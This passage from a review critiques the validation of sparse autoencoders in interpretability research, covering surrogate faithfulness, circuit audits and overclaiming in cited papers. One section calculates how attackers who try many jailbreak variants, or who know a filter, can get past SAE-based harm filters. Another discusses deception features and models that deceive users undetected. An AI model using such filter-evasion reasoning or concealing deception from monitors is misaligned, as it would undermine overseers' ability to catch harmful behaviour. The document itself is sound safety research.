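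Their main example trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and has a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. The five people who did this work also wrote the argument. Their other main example is Anthropic's research on circuits, including its claim that a model plans rhymes in advance. Later work with other transcoders has re-examined that claim. Anthropic's research shows what a discovery can look like, but it did not compare transcoders with another discovery method.

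As a claim about intended use, the argument needs its own validation. A tester could measure three things:

- The share of proposed concepts that hold up on new data, in a test that does not use the SAE. If a researcher tests 10,000 latents that are all unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% level, about 500 will look significant by chance.
- The share of real effects that the tool finds. This requires a case where the tester knows the effects, such as a language model trained to have several hidden biases.
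- The number of confirmed discoveries compared with another method, given the same time and money.

Peng and colleagues' point about errors applies only to false leads. Later tests can eliminate a bad candidate but cannot recover a concept that the SAE never proposed. This may be acceptable for a sociologist looking for ideas. But a safety auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no dangerous tendencies needs to know how much the SAE misses, and the harmful-intent study gives some reason for concern about such misses.

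The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones fits the results less neatly than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues matched SAEs with simple methods at finding accidental correlations in a dataset, which is a discovery task. Xie's SAE latent beat a baseline at steering towards better reasoning, even though that means acting on a known concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's study falls between the two, since they steered towards named concepts but used the SAE to determine which ones.

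The loss of information doesn't explain the failures either, because a representation with less information can make a better classifier if it leaves out misleading details. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs for this reason, and the outcome was not obvious beforehand.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction between discovery and action after seeing most of the results, so its fit to those results is weak evidence for it. A stronger test would classify new tasks as discovery or action before anyone runs them, and use strong baselines for both. Until such a test is done, the distinction seems a sensible guide to where SAEs are worth trying, but not an established explanation of when they work.

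### Useful and faithful are different

The headline example also shows that a surrogate can be useful without being faithful. The researcher wants to learn about headlines and readers, and can test a hypothesis on new headlines. The result doesn't depend on whether the SAE's latents match anything in the network that produced the text representations.

A faithful SAE can also fail at this task. Suppose Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent. A perfectly faithful SAE would then have no latent for it, so a classifier using one latent would fail. The dense probe would be more useful, but it would reveal little about how Gemma works. Smith and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a faithful SAE, although the poor result with the reconstructions suggests that their SAE had also lost information.

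Successful steering is a little more informative, because the tester intervenes in the original network. It shows only that pushing activations along a latent's direction makes the concept more likely to appear. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that it can also confirm what the latent represents, but their method holds the latent at a fixed value on every token, which ordinary text is unlikely to do. They describe steering as "controlled damage". Without intervention, the network might use a different mechanism to write about alcohol, so mechanistic faithfulness needs separate evidence.

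### Rare and adversarial inputs

Success on ordinary inputs says little about rare ones because an average barely counts them. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, a classifier's overall error rate is

$$E=(1-p)\,E_{\text{harmless}}+p\,E_{\text{harmful}} .$$

If 100 of every million requests are harmful ($p=0.0001$), a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.01%, even though it misses every harmful request. Average reconstruction error and agreement rates have the same problem, since an SAE can do extremely well on both while failing on every jailbreak.

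Collecting more harmful prompts helps only if they include more kinds of jailbreak. Smith and colleagues' out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts but only two new jailbreaks. If we treat these two as random draws from all possible kinds of jailbreak, and a share $q$ of those kinds would defeat a classifier, the chance that it handles both perfectly is $(1-q)^2$. This chance stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 78%, so even a perfect result could not rule out that most new kinds of jailbreak would defeat the classifier. The same limit applies to the dense probe's nearly perfect result.

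Attackers also don't choose inputs at random. If one variant in a thousand gets past a filter, an attacker who tries a thousand independent variants has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since $1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$. An attacker who knows how the filter works can search more efficiently. The six jailbreaks in the study were designed to defeat the language model, not the probe, so they don't test how well the probe withstands such a search.

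To support a claim about adversarial inputs, the tester has to search for failures as an attacker would, with a stated budget and knowledge of the filter. A proof can cover every input in a set, but Ladner and Althoff's certificates bound reconstruction error, not the number of harmful requests a filter misses.

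## Reviews of published claims and where they went too far

A certified bound on reconstruction error does not prove that a filter catches jailbreaks, so citing it as proof would be overclaiming. A critic who alleges overclaiming should quote the claim, state the evidence given for it, and identify the missing step between them. The critic should also report the paper's caveats, because a title can sound much stronger than the paper itself.

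### Three common errors

One error is to treat evidence that a surrogate was trained well as evidence that it is faithful to the original network. For example, a low training loss or agreement between random seeds does not show that the original network uses the surrogate's latents.

Another error is to show that a surrogate is faithful for one use or range of inputs and then call it faithful in general. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B in which the classification score rose by 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another. A researcher who tried only the first template would have reported a large gain without any evidence that it depended on the wording.

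Critics make a third error when they conclude that a method is wrong because it failed in use, without checking how it was implemented or trained. In CLaS-Bench, a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, directions computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5 and those computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. But the two methods were applied at different layers, and SAEs were available for only some layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the directions from ordinary activations were better in this comparison, but that the SAE's dictionary may not be the reason.

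*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons an SAE might have no latent for a concept somebody needs. The network may not represent the concept the way people do, in which case the SAE is working properly. The dictionary may also be too small, or the training text too narrow. In one case the paper cites, SAEs trained on general text lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one. In the AxBench dispute and the PyXAI bug, too, the method was only one possible cause of the problem.

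This defence can be abused because there is always another training setting to try. It is fairest when defenders of SAEs say in advance which checks an SAE must pass for its failure to count as evidence against the method.

### The audit of ten papers

In May 2026, Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined published claims with a standard from econometrics. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the data to support one causal explanation over its rivals. A study of whether a training course raises wages, for example, may assume that the people who took it would otherwise have earned the same as those who didn't. For SAEs, Lin and Liu list four such assumptions:

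- The dictionary recovers the network's own directions and not an arbitrary alternative.
- Its features do not split into simpler ones.
- Each feature corresponds to one concept.
- The dictionary includes every feature that matters causally.

A successful experiment can leave such assumptions untested. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a small example based on earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a network has three internal coordinates and outputs $g(h)=h_2+h_3$. On input A the coordinates are $(2,0,1)$ and on input B they are $(0,0,0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the third coordinate is responsible for the difference. A researcher now copies A's activation into B, but only along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$:

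$$h'_B=h_B+vv^{\top}(h_A-h_B)=(1,1,0),\qquad g(h'_B)=1 .$$

The output on B now equals the output on A, although the third coordinate has not changed. The experiment read a signal from the first coordinate, which the output ignores, and wrote it into the second, which is normally zero. The researcher has changed the output without finding the route the network uses. Copying the coordinates one at a time would reveal the mistake, because only the third changes the output when copied alone.

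Lin and Liu chose ten papers from several branches of interpretability, including three on SAEs or transcoders. One coder rated each paper on four dimensions and recorded the evidence for each rating:

| Dimension | What the coder looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How the abstract makes a causal claim | 2 explicitly but without naming a basis for it, 8 by implication |
| B | A statement of identification assumptions | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none |
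| C | A test that could falsify the claim | 0 with a full test, 3 with a partial one, 7 with none |
| D | A validation score used as causal support, with no separate statement of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

All three papers on SAEs or transcoders got a "yes" on dimension D. Both papers that separated validation from identification were critiques of validation methods.

The sample can show that well-known papers omit these statements but not how common the omission is, and Lin and Liu do not claim that it does. Even if they had drawn the ten papers at random, finding no dedicated section in any of them would be compatible with as many as 26% of all papers having one, since $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$.

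Some of the ratings are also debatable. The coder found no falsifiability test in the 2023 paper on SAEs by Bricken and colleagues, but they compared trained and random networks, and the results could have contradicted their claims.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently rate 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the raters. But the raters saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and branch of research. Sections on assumptions appear in the main text and can almost never be found from the abstract alone, so zero out of 30 adds very little to the audit of ten.

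Agreement on dimension B was also poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because it shows how unclearly papers state their assumptions. An unclear rating scheme would also lower agreement.

Lin and Liu also go too far when they write that the first assumption on their list "fails empirically". They cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. A small dictionary may lack room for everything, so this result shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete, not that either dictionary was arbitrary. Elsewhere Lin and Liu say more carefully that the decomposition is arbitrary *if* no standard set of features exists. The disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found between SAEs of equal size is better evidence for Lin and Liu's point.

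### Matching claims to evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, from October 2026, covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, which they selected from 194 candidates. They separate four things that a study might show: that an SAE recovered a known structure, that a description of a latent is accurate, that the original network uses the proposed mechanism, or that the SAE is useful for a task. They rate the evidence for particular claims instead of giving each paper one overall score. Their criteria, in shortened form, are:

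| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A description fits a latent | A label based on selected examples | The label also rules out difficult near misses and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
| A latent predicts something | A correlation in the training data | The prediction holds on new data, against a baseline with the same information |
| A latent belongs to a mechanism | It fires together with others, or behaviour changes in an uncontrolled test | Controlled interventions that account for reconstruction error and other pathways |
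| A latent can control behaviour | A few successful examples | Comparisons with other methods, including side effects and robustness |

The third row matters most for claims about circuits, and reconstruction error is a common way for such tests to go wrong. If a researcher edits an SAE's latents from $z$ to $z'$ and puts the decoded result back into the network, two things change at once: the latents, and everything that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Keeping the error fixes this. The edited activation is then

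$$h'=h+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z),$$

which equals the original when $z'=z$. But the edited activation may still be one that the network would never produce by itself.

In one of the survey's worked examples, Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents to explain how a language model handles grammatical agreement. They kept the reconstruction errors in the circuit and tested it with controlled interventions. Lamsiyah and colleagues judge that this is evidence for a real mechanism within the tested setting, but that a broader claim would need tests on other tasks and kinds of text. Sharkey and colleagues are less satisfied with error terms, because these contain everything the SAE could not explain. Both assessments can be right, since a circuit may correctly identify some causes and still leave much of the computation unexplained.

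Some researchers found latents that fire during reasoning and claimed that they represent abstract reasoning. Results from later tests, which inserted superficial cues into other texts or reworded texts without changing their meaning, weakened that claim. The latents may still be useful for steering the model's answers.

The survey is much larger than Lin and Liu's audit, and its 138 studies support its account of what researchers have tried. Its size does not make these judgements more certain, because they concern only a handful of examples that Lamsiyah and colleagues chose to illustrate their criteria. The judgements therefore can't be used to estimate how many SAE claims hold up.

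### Guidelines for auditing a circuit

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a conflict that peer review did not catch. Two teams studying how small neural networks learn mathematical group operations reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third team later found that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

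The paper, published in June 2026, calls for a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a result after publication and add failed replications or small corrections. Useful criticisms would develop into guidelines, and anyone could propose changes to them. Software would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn users if any of these turned out to be wrong.

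Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imagined medical study. The researchers in it identify parts of a model that seem to flag patients with signs of a heart attack, because restoring those parts raises the probability of the word "urgent". An auditor recalculates the effect as the difference in logits between "urgent" and "non-urgent", and much of it disappears. Suppose, for example, that restoring the parts changes the probabilities of "urgent", "non-urgent" and all other words from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both answers become twice as likely, so the difference in logits stays at $\ln 2$. The model is more likely to give one of the two answers, but the probability of "urgent" relative to "non-urgent" hasn't changed.

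They also tried a simple automated auditor. They gave a language model a written explanation of a toy circuit and asked whether the explanation contained evidence for each item on a checklist, such as causal tests, null baselines and results on new data. The circuit was for indirect object identification, working out who receives something in a sentence. The explanation passed eight of ten checks. It lacked results from several random seeds and did not examine ties during pruning. Pruning removes dispensable parts one at a time, so when two parts are equally dispensable, an arbitrary choice between them can change the final circuit.

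These omissions are worth catching, but the trial shows only that a language model can apply the checklist to one short text. The auditor ran no code, so an explanation with invented results could have passed. The verdicts of Bai and colleagues' MechEvalAgent matched those of human judges much less often when it could read only a project's report. A better trial would mix correct explanations with deliberately broken ones and count how many of the broken ones the auditor caught using the checklist. Lan and colleagues present their version as an illustration and warn against taking any checklist as proof that a study is right.

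### Validation in *Open Problems*

Sharkey and colleagues write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in the field. They divide the work into three steps: break a network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. Validation means asking whether the description makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. They suggest several tests:

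- Predict when a component will be active on new inputs, or what will happen if somebody removes it.
- Explain an unusual failure, or use the explanation to construct an input that makes the network fail.
- Replace part of the network with a handwritten version based on the explanation.
- Try the interpretability method on a network whose algorithm is already known.
- Use the explanation for a practical task, preferably in competition with other methods.

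These tests do not all support the same conclusion. Trying a method on a known algorithm, like trying it on planted features, tests the method but does not show whether an explanation of another network is right. Success on a practical task may show only that the explanation is useful. The handwritten replacement is more demanding because the researcher must state the whole explanation precisely enough to run it.

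They seem too strict in calling a hypothesis invalid whenever two methods describe a component differently. The second method may be the faulty one, or the two may describe different things, such as what makes a latent fire and what the latent does afterwards. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate whether the hypothesis is wrong.

### Three early claims about SAEs

SAEs became popular through a few papers from 2023 and 2024. Three of the claims in these papers are worth examining as history because later authors have cited them to support conclusions that go well beyond them.

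**Recovering the network's features.** Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition is useful to a network only if its features are sparse. They took this to suggest that "we may be able to recover the network's features" by finding directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild each activation vector.

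Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can verify that there are directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct the network's activations, to within the reconstruction error. Showing that people can interpret the latents validates the latents for reading and labelling. Neither result is enough to conclude that the latents are the network's own features, which would also require showing that the reconstruction is unique, since other sparse reconstructions may exist.

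Cunningham and colleagues qualified their claim with "may". Korznikov and colleagues' later synthetic tests suggest that recovery is possible under some conditions but far from guaranteed. The original sentence claimed no more than this, so it was not an overclaim.

A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had found a large number of interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. In a short summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic says it has evidence "that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons". Anthropic limits the method to small transformers and describes the result as a path towards understanding larger networks.

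The summary reports that the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary before training, so this number describes the surrogate and does not measure how many features the network has.

The evidence that the latents were interpretable validated them as something for people to read in one very small network. The comparison with random networks suggested that training made them interpretable. The claims that the latents are units of the network's computation, and that the same would be true in larger models, were still inferences.

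Later results have weakened the inference about larger models. In Heap and colleagues' largest model, interpretability scores no longer clearly separated trained networks from random ones. Neurons have also done better than many people expected. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ye and colleagues that found a transformer's built-in units to be nearly as interpretable as SAE latents, and a 2026 paper by Arora and colleagues that found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be sparse. These results don't refute the claim about the one-layer network, but they do mean that we can't assume latents are better than neurons in a large model without comparing the two.

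**Features related to deception.** *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and reported interpretable features, including some related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Sharkey and colleagues note that editing the model based on these interpretations changed its behaviour predictably.

The edits validated the chosen latents for steering in the examples the team tried. They don't establish that a latent for deception would reveal when the model is deceiving somebody, as a reader might infer. Testing that requires cases where the model deceives and cases where it doesn't, and a count of the deceptions the latent misses.

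The original paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, does not make this inference. Its introduction describes the research as very preliminary and warns readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features". A model may know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone.

Later studies suggest the warning was justified. Smith and colleagues found no single latent that could identify harmful requests. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which the output of an SAE with 16 million latents replaced activations in GPT-4. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power, so even this very large dictionary had lost much of the information the network used. These results make it unsafe to assume that a dictionary contains a reliable latent for every dangerous tendency. However, they come from other models and other SAEs,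 and they don't show that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were false.

Lin and Liu gave the paper the worst rating on three of their four dimensions, despite its caveats. This may be fair, because the caveats quoted here concern what a feature implies about behaviour, while the audit looked for the assumptions under which a latent would be one of the model's own features.

### Exploratory science and lost hedges

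Researchers can reasonably reply that they were exploring. A new field has to try out ideas before anyone knows how to certify them, and requiring full validation of every latent would have ruled out much of the work that later critics relied on. Sharkey and colleagues accept that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Lan and colleagues agree that exploration should be the norm while good practice is still unclear, but they argue that minimal, revisable guidelines would not prevent exploration and that standards will be harder to introduce once the literature has grown.

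The reply works well for the three papers above, which mostly stated what they had not shown, but less well for people who cite them, because a paper's caveats help only people who read them.

Bronsdon's *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, an article on the website of the AI company Galileo, overstates the paper's result. It says that human raters found that 70% of the latents corresponded to single concepts, but its introduction claims that SAEs "make AI 70% interpretable". The share of latents that people can label is not the share of a network's behaviour that they can explain. Bronsdon also promises help with "auditing reasoning" and building safer models, and says that the paper studied GPT-2 Small, when it studied a one-layer transformer. Lin and Liu, who are much more careful readers, also say that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2.

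Bronsdon's article is marketing, so it is weak evidence about what happens in safety arguments. A stronger example would be a safety case, or a company's submission to a regulator, that relied on an SAE result and left out its caveats. Some safety research keeps such caveats. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites Templeton and colleagues for extracting features from very large models, and immediately adds that whether such methods give a complete understanding is a separate question.

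Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what justifies it. This would at least put the most important qualification where people who cite a paper are likely to see it. They acknowledge that such statements could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers ask which result would count against each assumption. For the claim about deception features, one such result would be a model that deceives its users while the latent does not activate.
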